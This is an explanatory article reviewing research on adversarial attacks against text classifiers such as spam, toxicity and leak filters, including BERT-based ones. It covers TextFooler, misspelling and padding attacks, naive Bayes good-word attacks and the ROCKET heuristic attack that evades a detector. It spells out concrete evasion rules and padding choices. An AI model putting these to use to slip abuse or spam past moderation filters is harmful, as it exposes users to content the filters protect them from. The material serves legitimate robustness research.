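# Why strong defences for text classifiers fail against simple attacks

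## What are text classifiers, and how are they attacked and defended?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as spam or not spam. Email providers use classifiers to filter junk mail, social networks use them to find abuse, shops use them to catch fake reviews, and companies use them to stop outgoing messages that contain passwords or other secrets. People whose text would be blocked have a reason to try to get past the classifier. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers were already showing in 2004 how to alter messages so that simple spam filters would misclassify them.

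An adversarial example is an altered text that the classifier gets wrong although a human would still label it correctly. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. Much of the research on defences has concentrated on elaborate attacks, in which a program searches for the best words to change. Some defences that work well against those attacks have failed against misspellings, split words and harmless padding, partly because of how classifiers process text and partly because of how researchers have defined an attack.

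### From text to score

A classifier computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces called tokens. The program looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary and replaces it with a list of numbers called an embedding. Training has adjusted these embeddings so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. A neural network then combines the embeddings into a score. Suppose the operator of a spam filter has set the threshold at 0.8. The filter blocks a message that scores 0.93, but an attacker can get the message through by lowering its score to 0.79, which is still high.

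Misspellings do their damage at the vocabulary. Many older classifiers used whole words as tokens and replaced every word missing from the vocabulary with one and the same "unknown" token. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and a frequent victim in this literature, uses subword tokens instead: it keeps common words whole and breaks other words into the longest pieces its vocabulary contains. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, traced the effect on a line from a film review that ends "something rather beautiful about human nature". One wrong letter in the last word is enough to lose it:

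| Text | Whole-word tokens | BERT's subword tokens |
|---|---|---|
| human nature | human, nature | human, nature |
| human natuee | human, unknown | human, nat, ##ue, ##e |

The hash marks show that a piece continues a word. The embeddings of "nat", "ue" and "e" do not combine to give the meaning of "nature". In the same line, "rathee", a misspelling of "rather", produces a token for "rat".

Kumar and colleagues then replaced random characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. On long film reviews, BERT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.79 with 5% of characters replaced, and to 0.62 with 10%. The score fell even though they had put the same kind of typos into the training data.

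Random typos mostly land on words that matter little to the classifier's prediction. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), a single typo in the most informative word of each short review cut BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. A typo in a random word cut it only to 86.1%, and one in the least informative word to 91.7%.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that misspellings do more damage to classifiers that use subword tokens than to word-level ones, even though part of the misspelled word survives. For a word-level classifier, nearly every misspelling of "nature" produces the same unknown token, so the attacker has few distinct inputs to try. With subwords or single characters, each typo produces a different input, and the attacker can try dozens and keep the most damaging one. A single well-chosen character edit per sentence cut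 BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8% on a two-way task, where random guessing would score about 50%.

### What the attacker knows and may change

Any claim that a classifier resists attack needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could show that the defence fails.

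The experiments of Pruthi and colleagues show what the "able to change" part looks like for text. Their attacker may swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, insert one, or replace one with a keyboard neighbour. The edits must fall inside a word, so the first and last letters stay put, and the attacker may not touch words of fewer than four letters or very common words such as "the". All the altered versions of a text that these rules allow form its perturbation set. For a classifier *C*, a text *s* with correct label *y*, and a perturbation set *A(s)*, Pruthi and colleagues define robustness as

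E<sub>s</sub> [ min<sub>s′ ∈ A(s)</sub> 1(C(s′) = y) ]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over texts. The minimum makes this a worst-case measure: one error anywhere in the set, and the text counts as lost.

The rules are a guess about which changes leave a text readable. Pruthi and colleagues based theirs on psychological studies of how people read words with jumbled inner letters. Their guess is reasonable but narrow. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) includes the sentence "Adversarial attacksare harmless", which is easy to read but falls outside their perturbation set because it is missing a space between words.

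The broadest of NIST's categories of attacker knowledge is the white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) gives HotFlip (2018) as an early example for text. HotFlip picks replacement words using the model's gradients, which measure how the score would respond to a small change in each input. Few real attackers know this much about a model, but researchers assume it to test the worst case.

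An attacker who can't see the model's internals may still be able to submit texts and read the confidence scores. NIST calls these attacks "score-based", while papers on text attacks, such as *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), often call them "soft-label". Decision-only access ("decision-based" or "hard-label") is more restrictive, because the attacker sees only whether a text passes or is blocked. Someone who posts a comment and checks whether it appears has this kind of access.

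An attacker who sees only the victim model's top label can still mount an elaborate attack. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes one that works on a population of altered texts and favours word replacements that bring them closer in meaning to the original. Such attacks require many queries to the model. NIST reports that recent black-box methods, across all kinds of data, typically need fewer than 1,000, which is still a lot of messages to send through a spam filter unnoticed. *From Hero to Zéroe* calls synonym attacks implausible for spammers because the attacker would need either inside knowledge of the model or unrestrained access to its predictions.

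### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuilt 16 published attacks in one software library and found that they could assemble each from four parts. A goal function determines whether an attempt has succeeded, usually by checking that the label has changed. Constraints rule out altered texts that stray too far from the original. A transformation generates candidate changes, and a search method picks which candidates to pursue. Three of the attacks, all with the goal of changing the label, look like this:

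| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Replace a word with a near-synonym | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Most important words first |
| DeepWordBug | Insert, delete, swap or substitute characters | Number of character edits | Most important words first |
| HotFlip (word version) | Replace a word, guided by gradients | Word similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search, which pursues several partly altered texts at once |

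The transformation and the constraints together fix the perturbation set. The search only explores it.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack called TextFooler. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a BERT classifier labels the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, and TextFooler has to change the sentence so that the classifier labels it negative.

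It begins by finding out which words matter. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text, and records how far the confidence in the correct label drops:

I(w) = F<sub>Y</sub>(X) − F<sub>Y</sub>(X without w)

Here *F<sub>Y</sub>* is the victim's score for the correct label *Y*. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance, so such words rank higher. It then sorts the words by importance and drops common ones such as "the".

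Next, TextFooler tries to replace the top word, which is "perfect" in this example. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a set of embeddings built for finding synonyms, with a minimum similarity of 0.7 on a scale where 1 is identical. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses a separate model to compare the new sentence's meaning with the old one's, and discards those below a preset similarity. It then tests the remaining candidates on the victim model. If any of them flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. In this example, "spotless" flips the label, and BERT labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

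TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6%, changing about 14% of the words and using an average of 827 queries per review. On one-sentence film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with an average of 166 queries. Most of the effect comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on the film reviews fell only to 68.3%. The ranking uses confidence scores, so an attacker who sees only the classifier's decisions cannot run TextFooler as published. The attack and the models it was tested on date from 2019 or earlier, so these figures don't show how a current filter would fare.

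It is less clear how many of the altered texts keep their meaning. Human judges gave altered film reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time. But Morris, Lifland and colleagues found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that the changes made by two leading synonym attacks often did not preserve meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. I would not rely on a synonym attack's success rate without some human check of the altered texts.

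In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should start from what real attackers want. A spammer, for example, may care less about grammar than a researcher does.

### Strong and weak attacks

An attack is strong if its search uses a lot of information or computation, and weak if it uses little of either. Carlini and colleagues rank gradient-based attacks as by far the most powerful, because gradients give the attacker much more information about the model than its answers alone.

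*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) formalises the underlying idea for image classifiers. The true adversarial risk *L* is the worst loss in each input's perturbation set, averaged over inputs. Researchers usually can't compute it because the set is too big. For example, a 20-word sentence with ten possible synonyms for each word has more than 10<sup>20</sup> versions. Instead, they run a particular attack *f* and measure the risk *L̂(f)* from the errors it finds. The measured risk can't exceed the true risk, and the gap between them, *L* − *L̂(f)*, represents the errors the attack missed. A weak attack is likely to leave a large gap, and some defences widen it by making errors harder to find without removing them, which is known as gradient masking.

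So "strong" describes how an attack searches, but its success depends just as much on the set of changes it searches. Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on a small sentiment classifier with 77.3% accuracy on unaltered text. HotFlip, which has full use of the classifier's gradients, reduced accuracy to 64.6%. DeepWordBug, which edits characters and needs only confidence scores, reduced it to 23.5%. HotFlip probably did less damage because its constraints permit only a few close word swaps, so even a thorough search may find none that fools the classifier.

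The weakest attacks are simple heuristic attacks, which use rules of thumb such as adding typos or padding. They require no search, model, gradients or expertise, but they may still get a message past the classifier.

### Families of defence

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts most defences into adversarial training, methods that control the perturbation, and certification. Methods that control the perturbation include both correcting texts and detecting attacks, which are worth distinguishing.

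In adversarial training, developers attack their own classifier and train it on the altered texts with the correct labels. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that such training typically targets specific attacks, and the protection sometimes doesn't extend to others. When Morris and colleagues trained their small classifier against DeepWordBug, its accuracy under that attack rose from 23.5% to 44.7%, but its accuracy under Pruthi and colleagues' typo attack stayed at about 58%.

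Input correction cleans up a text before the classifier receives it. Pruthi and colleagues placed a word recogniser in front of BERT, which raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 75%. The recogniser predicts each intended word from the typed word's first and last letters, the unordered letters between them, and the surrounding words. Ordinary spelling correctors are less certain to help. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) points out that their main purpose is to fix accidental typos, whereas some people misspell words deliberately to evade filters.

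An attack detector flags texts that appear altered so that the system can block or try to repair them. However, NIST cites work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and a later result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a classifier that resists them.

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no text in a stated perturbation set changes the classifier's answer. One method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If enough of the copies agree, a guarantee follows mathematically. The proof covers only the stated set, so a certificate for synonym swaps offers no guarantee against a missing space. Carlini and colleagues also caution that it covers only the particular inputs examined.

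## What counts as success for someone evading a text filter?

An insult posted to a website succeeds once the comment appears and its target understands it. Chen and colleagues argue that real attackers want to get past the filter and convey a harmful message, and that neither aim requires them to hide their changes to the text. Most published attacks nonetheless try to keep the altered text fluent and close to the original. Chen and colleagues think researchers have confused this use of adversarial examples with others, such as producing extra training data, which does require clean texts with small changes.

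They illustrate the difference with a rude sentence about a toaster. A published synonym attack called PWWS turns "place" into "topographic" and "toaster" into "wassailer". Their example of a real-world attack puts a space in the middle of the swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end. The second version looks odder but is still easy to read.

### Four complaints and a ranking

Chen and colleagues have four complaints about earlier research:

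- **Score access.** Most attacks search for good changes by reading the victim model's confidence scores or gradients. Chen and colleagues want research to concentrate on decision-only access, which is more realistic for tasks such as hate-speech detection.
- **Imperceptibility.** Many attacks reject any altered text that strays too far from the original or reads awkwardly. Chen and colleagues consider these limits unnecessary as long as the harmful content survives.
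- **Queries.** Word-substitution attacks often query the victim model hundreds of times for each text, which makes them unlikely in practice.
- **Expertise.** Many attacks depend on synonym databases or additional language models, as if every attacker were an experienced practitioner. People who post abuse try whatever tricks occur to them.

They also object that only three of the 11 attack papers they surveyed tested anything resembling a security problem. Two of those tested on fake news and one on hate speech. The rest used tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive.

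The complaint about expertise seems the weakest of the four. A person can run an attack without understanding it once someone has packaged it as software, and free libraries already contain many of the published attacks. But packaging does not resolve the first and third complaints, because the software still needs access to the filter's scores and a filter that allows hundreds of attempts.

Chen and colleagues then rank what an attacker wants:

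| Goal | How to measure it | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the filter | Attack success rate | First |
| Keep the harmful meaning | Validity, as judged by people | First |
| Use little computation and few queries | Number of queries | First |
| Make only small changes | Number of character edits | Second |
| Produce fluent, grammatical text | Grammar errors, and how unlikely a language model finds the text | Second |

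What makes an attack valid depends on the task. To evade a toxicity filter, the text must still convey the abuse. For a filter that stops leaks, it must still convey the secret, and for a spam filter, the illegal or time-wasting message. An attacker can therefore add any amount of unrelated text without reducing validity. For example, an insult followed by a paragraph praising the weather is still an insult. Film reviews, the usual test material, are different because adding a paragraph of praise to a hostile review might change the correct label.

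### When the reader has to be fooled too

The ranking applies when goals conflict. Chen and colleagues concede that the lower-ranked goals still matter, since spam emails and fake news are more likely to get the response the attacker wants if they are fluent and look natural.

Other researchers take that concession much further. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, argue that an attack on a system whose output people read must produce text that is both valid and natural, meaning that readers believe a person wrote it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which may fail to trick its recipient if its vocabulary and grammar are awkward. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, make the same case for phishing and for reviews written to get past filters. A review that gets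 past the filter still fails if shoppers dismiss it as machine-made.

Readers at the other extreme cooperate. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally shared PDF. They know someone has altered the file, but they do not care as long as they can still read it.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the attacker needs from the reader. Abuse only has to be understood, as does a leaked password if the recipient is an accomplice. Phishing, fake news and fake reviews have to be believed. Chen and colleagues' ranking fits the first group well but fits fake reviews badly, even though their benchmark includes two collections of reviews. A fake review does harm by persuading people, so preserving its "inauthentic" content achieves little if the text looks tampered with.

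Naturalness also matters when a human moderator checks what the filter has passed, or when an attacker sends so many messages that a visible pattern would reveal them. Even so, synonym attacks are not the obvious choice for a phisher, who could write a different email instead.

### How people respell words

Chen and colleagues support their account with five altered posts from Chinese social media. Three of the posts change, drop or insert characters, and two add irrelevant words. Five posts can show that these tricks exist, but not how common they are.

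In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted over 600,000 respellings written by people from more than 18 million texts. The texts came from nine datasets chosen because they contained abuse, rumours or sensitive searches. The researchers' method, ANTHRO, relies on the observation that a respelled word usually still sounds like the original.

ANTHRO builds on Soundex, a system for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and converts the other consonants to digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues changed it to treat look-alike characters such as "0" and "o" as the same, and to keep more of the opening letters. With two letters kept, "dirty" and "dirrrty" share the code DI630. To find respellings of a word, ANTHRO looks up every collected word with the same code and keeps those within a set number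 of character edits of the original.

People alter spellings in more varied ways than attack programs do when they generate typos. They repeat letters ("diiirty"), insert hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), swap in letters that sound alike ("republikan") and use capitals to make a point ("democRATs"). Le and colleagues found no fixed set of rules behind these changes.

They also checked the overlap from the other direction, by asking how many machine-made misspellings occur in real comments. They had three published attacks generate every variant they could of a list of offensive words. TextBugger imitates typos and swaps in look-alike symbols, VIPER adds accents to letters, and DeepWordBug, in the version they ran, substitutes look-alike characters. For Reddit they used five words and counted a variant if at least 50 different people had written it. For news sites they used over 3,000 words and searched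 34 million comments. The table sets those shares beside each attack's success against RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on a toxic-comment task:

| Source of the misspellings | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments | Success with no cleaning | Success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% | 77% | 68% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% | 52% | 2% |
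| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% | 84% | 80% |

The Reddit figures rest on small counts, with 126 of 244 variants for TextBugger and only 31 variants each for VIPER and DeepWordBug. ANTHRO has an advantage because its misspellings came from online comments. The shares also don't measure how much of people's actual writing the attack programs reproduce. TextBugger generated about 152,000 variants for the news test, and a program that tries every possible typo will produce many that nobody uses.

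The "cleaning" in the last column was three steps that a filter's operator could add: removing accents, converting look-alike characters to ordinary letters, and running a neural spelling corrector called NeuSpell. The first two steps made VIPER and DeepWordBug, whose changes follow fixed rules that a program can reverse, almost completely ineffective. After all three steps, TextBugger and ANTHRO still succeeded 66.3% and 73.7% of the time, respectively, averaged over three tasks and two models.

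Le and colleagues give two reasons why spelling correctors struggle with human respellings. Correctors learn from lists of common mistakes or from randomly shuffled letters, and they usually assume that a misspelling is only a few edits from the real word. An attacker can exceed any edit limit by repeating a letter, and needs only one variant that the corrector misses.

Training helped more, but mainly against human respellings. Le and colleagues adversarially trained BERT on respellings collected from a separate set of news comments, which cut ANTHRO's success on toxic comments from 72% to 41%. They also built a classifier that uses only the sound codes of words, which cut ANTHRO's success to 14%. But an attack that could choose between human respellings and TextBugger's typos succeeded 82% of the time against ordinary BERT, 72% against the retrained BERT and 86% against the sound-based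 classifier, which therefore did slightly worse than no defence.

These success rates come from a search that uses confidence scores to choose the most damaging respelling of the most important word. Chen and colleagues consider access to those scores unrealistic. Le and colleagues also ran a simpler test without the search, in which they replaced random words in 200 toxic texts with human respellings and submitted them to Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service that the New York Times and Reddit, among others, had adopted. Its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of each text altered, and to 0.82 with half. The combined attack lowered it to 0.12, but random respelling is probably closer to what an ordinary commenter can do.

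People respell words to emphasise an opinion, as in "democRATs", as well as to disguise words that a platform might censor. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Yiran and colleagues, 2023) describes both motives and presents a public database of more than two million words and respellings. The respellings are associated with hostility whichever the motive. In November 2021, 67% of the tweets returned by a search for "democrats" were negative, compared with 87% when the search also included its respellings. For "vaccine", the share rose from 46% to 61%. A filter could use respelling as a warning sign, but it would also flag people who were only being sarcastic.

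### Good words in spam

Spammers were padding their messages to evade filters long before anyone attacked BERT. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) described the "good word attack", in which a spammer inserts or appends words typical of legitimate email, and called it one of the most common techniques for beating filters.

It is easiest to see why it works in a naive Bayes filter, a simple statistical classifier that was common at the time. The filter learns how often each word *w* occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and adds up the evidence:

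score = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + Σ<sub>w</sub> log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 0, and a spam message scores 6. Adding a word that is four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam changes the score by log(1/4), or about −1.4. Adding five such words lowers the score to about −0.9, so the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

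The choice of words matters a great deal. A word like "the" is about as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so its ratio is close to 1, the logarithm of that ratio is close to 0, and adding more of it does not help. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports Lowd and Meek's finding that adding random or common words did not work against a naive Bayes filter. But *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that, in tests of naive Bayes and another statistical filter, adding a fairly small number of well-chosen, easily identified words could let through around half of the spam that the filters had been blocking.

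A spammer can find good words without seeing the filter's confidence scores. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to the filter and watches which ones arrive. A passive attack relies on guessing, because the spammer gets no feedback. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that later researchers guessed by taking the most frequent words in legitimate messages, which any spammer could do with a collection of ordinary email.

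Padding and misspelling do not work equally well on every filter, so a defender cannot assume that a trick that is dangerous to one classifier will be dangerous to another. The 2025 analysis describes an experiment in which splitting up and disguising words had little effect on a spam filter's accuracy, while adding and substituting words reduced it severely. This is nearly the opposite of what the damage single typos do to BERT would suggest.

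In more recent emails, spammers have taken some care over how their messages look. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) found 186 emails that broke up spam-like words with characters the recipient could not see, and 23 that inserted whole words. Hidden characters mangle the word the filter receives, but the recipient still sees a normal word. The message looks natural, as the critics of Chen and colleagues would predict, but the spammer achieves this through formatting rather than a careful choice of synonyms.

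### Gradients, scores and queries

In machine-learning security more broadly, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, a collaboration between industry and academia, could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), also about network intrusion, still cites the lack of any concrete evidence of such attacks.

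Such attacks may have gone unnoticed, because a company that receives an evasive message has little way of knowing whether a program or a person chose the words. Still, the failure to find them fits the rest of the evidence, since an attacker who can get through by adding a hyphen has no reason to do anything harder.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence of what attackers could do if they wanted to. The survey asked 271 practitioners about who could see and query the AI systems they worked on. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack, the kind that uses gradients, in only 4.1% of cases. They had enough access for an attack that doesn't require seeing inside the model in 34.6% of cases.

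They then compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the smallest number that 11 published black-box attacks need:

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining practitioners did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that access is mostly all or nothing, while research concentrates on a middle range of access that few systems use. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows unlimited queries, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. About 24% of practitioners allow at least 1,000 queries (the sum of the last three rows).

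The survey covered AI systems of all kinds, from cars to healthcare. A spam filter is unusual among them because it has to accept text from strangers, so its operator cannot block all queries. The operator can still withhold the scores and notice when one sender submits 500 versions of the same message. The survey therefore supports Chen and colleagues on gradients, but only partially on queries.

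### Do word-substitution attacks keep the meaning?

Chen and colleagues make preserving meaning a first-priority goal, and their critics want it too. This is usually easy with images, because a picture of a panda still shows a panda after slight noise is added. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) points out that changing one word can reverse a sentence. An attack on a sentiment classifier could succeed by replacing "amazing" with "awful" if nobody checked that the correct label had stayed the same. Xu, Zhong and colleagues tested six attacks and found that most fooled the classifier, but often with unnatural language or a changed label. Quality also fell as they pushed the attacks to fool the classifier more often.

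Morris and colleagues asked human judges whether two leading synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the passages they changed. Earlier studies had usually asked whether the two texts were "similar", but people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ. In one successful attack, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The judges rated their agreement that the meaning was preserved from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

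In a grammar check, 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by GeneticAttack had more errors than the originals. Many were errors people rarely make. The pattern "a" followed by a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", turned up 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter TextFooler. It used the same search but demanded much closer synonyms and much closer sentences, and rejected any change that introduced a grammar error. They set the two similarity thresholds by finding the level at which human judges agreed that the meaning had survived. Success against BERT collapsed:

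| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence-pair reasoning (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence-pair reasoning (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop in success came from requiring closer synonyms. Removing that requirement brought success on Yelp back up to 74.6%, while removing the grammar check raised it only from 5.3% to 5.8%. The true share of valid attacks probably lies between the two columns, because a threshold strict enough to exclude most bad substitutions will also exclude some good ones. The results therefore don't show that only 5% to 15% of the original successes were valid.

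Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest human study so far. They tested nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers trained on three sets of film and business reviews, producing 25,283 successful attacks. From these and from unaltered reviews, they drew more than 3,000 texts to show to 378 adults. They recruited 178 of the adults through social media and university networks and the rest through a paid survey site. In the first part of the questionnaire, each person saw five altered and five original texts in random order and judged whether each review was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, participants saw altered texts next to the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

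| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
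| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that readers put 28% of the altered texts in the wrong category. But readers also got 11% of the originals wrong, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. The effect varied widely between attacks. Readers did barely better than chance on texts altered by BAE and CLARE, but for four of the nine attacks they labelled the altered texts about as accurately as the originals.

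TextFooler is one of those four despite its poor rating from Morris and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. A review can remain recognisably negative after losing most of its content, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that TextFooler's texts scored only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. The details matter to a spammer or a blackmailer. If "bill" is replaced with some other word in a demand for money, the message may still sound threatening, but its recipient will not know what to pay.

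Every attack did worse on naturalness. Readers suspected 60% of the altered texts and picked out 45% of the changed words in the texts they suspected. Unclear meaning seems to have made them more suspicious than bad grammar did. They suspected 87% of the altered texts they found least clear and 26% of those they found clearest. They were no more likely to suspect texts in which they noticed grammar errors.

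All the texts were English reviews of at most 50 words. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled evenly across light and heavy alterations, so the averages do not describe what each attack typically produces. They left out character-level attacks, arguing that people notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. The second reason looks doubtful, given how well human respellings survived a spelling corrector.

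Work from 2025 suggests that the problem with synonyms persists. Tonni and colleagues showed people pairs of original and TextFooler-altered texts with the changed words highlighted, and asked how close the two were. The judges rated only 9.8% of customer reviews and 17.1% of film reviews "very close". In one review about importing cables "from the us and china", TextFooler replaced "china" with "porcelain". Elsewhere it changed "my next full years bill" to "my next holistic aged lois", where "lois" is French for "laws".

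Tonni and colleagues looked at changed names, mismatched word endings and foreign words. Only changed names had a statistically significant link to worse ratings, and the three together explained less than 1% of the variation between texts. New rules against these oddities improved the altered texts in a further human evaluation. But something else must account for most of what makes these texts seem far from the originals, presumably ordinary synonyms that don't quite fit.

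### How invalid successes distort a defence's test

Researchers usually test a defence on altered texts that have already fooled the undefended classifier, and count how many the defended classifier gets right. In doing so, they assume that every altered text still deserves its original label. If an attack has turned an insult into nonsense, they still count blocking it as correct and letting it through as an error.

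Suppose an attack gets 100 messages past a toxicity filter, but 30 of them no longer insult anyone. If all 100 count as successes, a defence that blocks those 30 and 20 of the 70 real insults scores 50%, even though it stops only 29% of the real insults. A better defence that blocks 50 of the real insults (71%) and none of the harmless messages would get the same score.

The error is more likely to inflate the measured performance of some defences than of others. A detector can learn to look for rare words in odd places, such as the substitute "wassailer". It will do well on a test set full of these substitutes, but may not have learned to catch a split swear word followed by "peace".

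Invalid examples can also end up in training data. Morris and colleagues retrained BERT on 7,382 texts generated by the original TextFooler and, separately, on 825 from the stricter version. BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly with the larger set and rose slightly with the smaller one. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

Differing definitions of success also distort comparisons between attacks, and so affect which attack researchers choose to test a defence. Because TextFooler accepted worse substitutions, it had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack, and its search looked better. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

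## How did six typing tricks get past a leading defence?

Chen and colleagues built ROCKET, an attack based on their view of real attackers, which misspells words at random and adds padding. They used it to fool a BERT classifier, then ran the successful texts through FGWS, an attack detector they considered the state of the art. On abusive tweets, FGWS flagged 86% of TextFooler's texts but only 30% of ROCKET's. This result needs careful interpretation because its designers built FGWS to catch synonyms, while ROCKET changed the tweets mostly by adding 180 copies of the word "peace".

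### Six rules and a random search

ROCKET stands for "real-world attack based on heuristic rules". Chen and colleagues gathered possible rules from altered posts by real users, experienced practitioners, research papers, reports of attack competitions and their own intuition. They kept the ones that were common, needed little computation and required no outside knowledge such as a synonym database.

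| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | foolish → foo lish |
| Insert an irrelevant character | foolish → foo^lish |
| Delete a character | foolish → foolih |
| Swap two neighbouring characters | foolish → fooilsh |
| Substitute a character | foolish → foo1ish |
| Add distracting words | foolish → foolish peace peace |

The last rule is a crude version of the good word attack on early spam filters. To find distracting words, Chen and colleagues counted which words were more frequent in the category the attacker wants, such as legitimate email, and chose ones that would not interfere with the message. They settled on one word or symbol for each task:

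| Task | Padding | Copies before the text | Copies after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news | reuters | 5 | 30 |
| Fake reviews | up | 3 | 8 |
| Abuse | peace | 0 | 180 |
| Spam | > | 10 | 30 |
| Sensitive information | any | 0 | 20 |

They chose "reuters" because newspaper names often appear at the start or end of a news story, and ">" because it sometimes separates passages in emails.

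ROCKET's only feedback is whether the classifier passes or blocks each text. It first adds the padding, then lists the words of the original text, except very common ones such as "the". It picks a few of these at random, misspells them with randomly chosen rules and queries the classifier. If the classifier still blocks the text, ROCKET tries other misspellings up to a limit, then moves on to different words.

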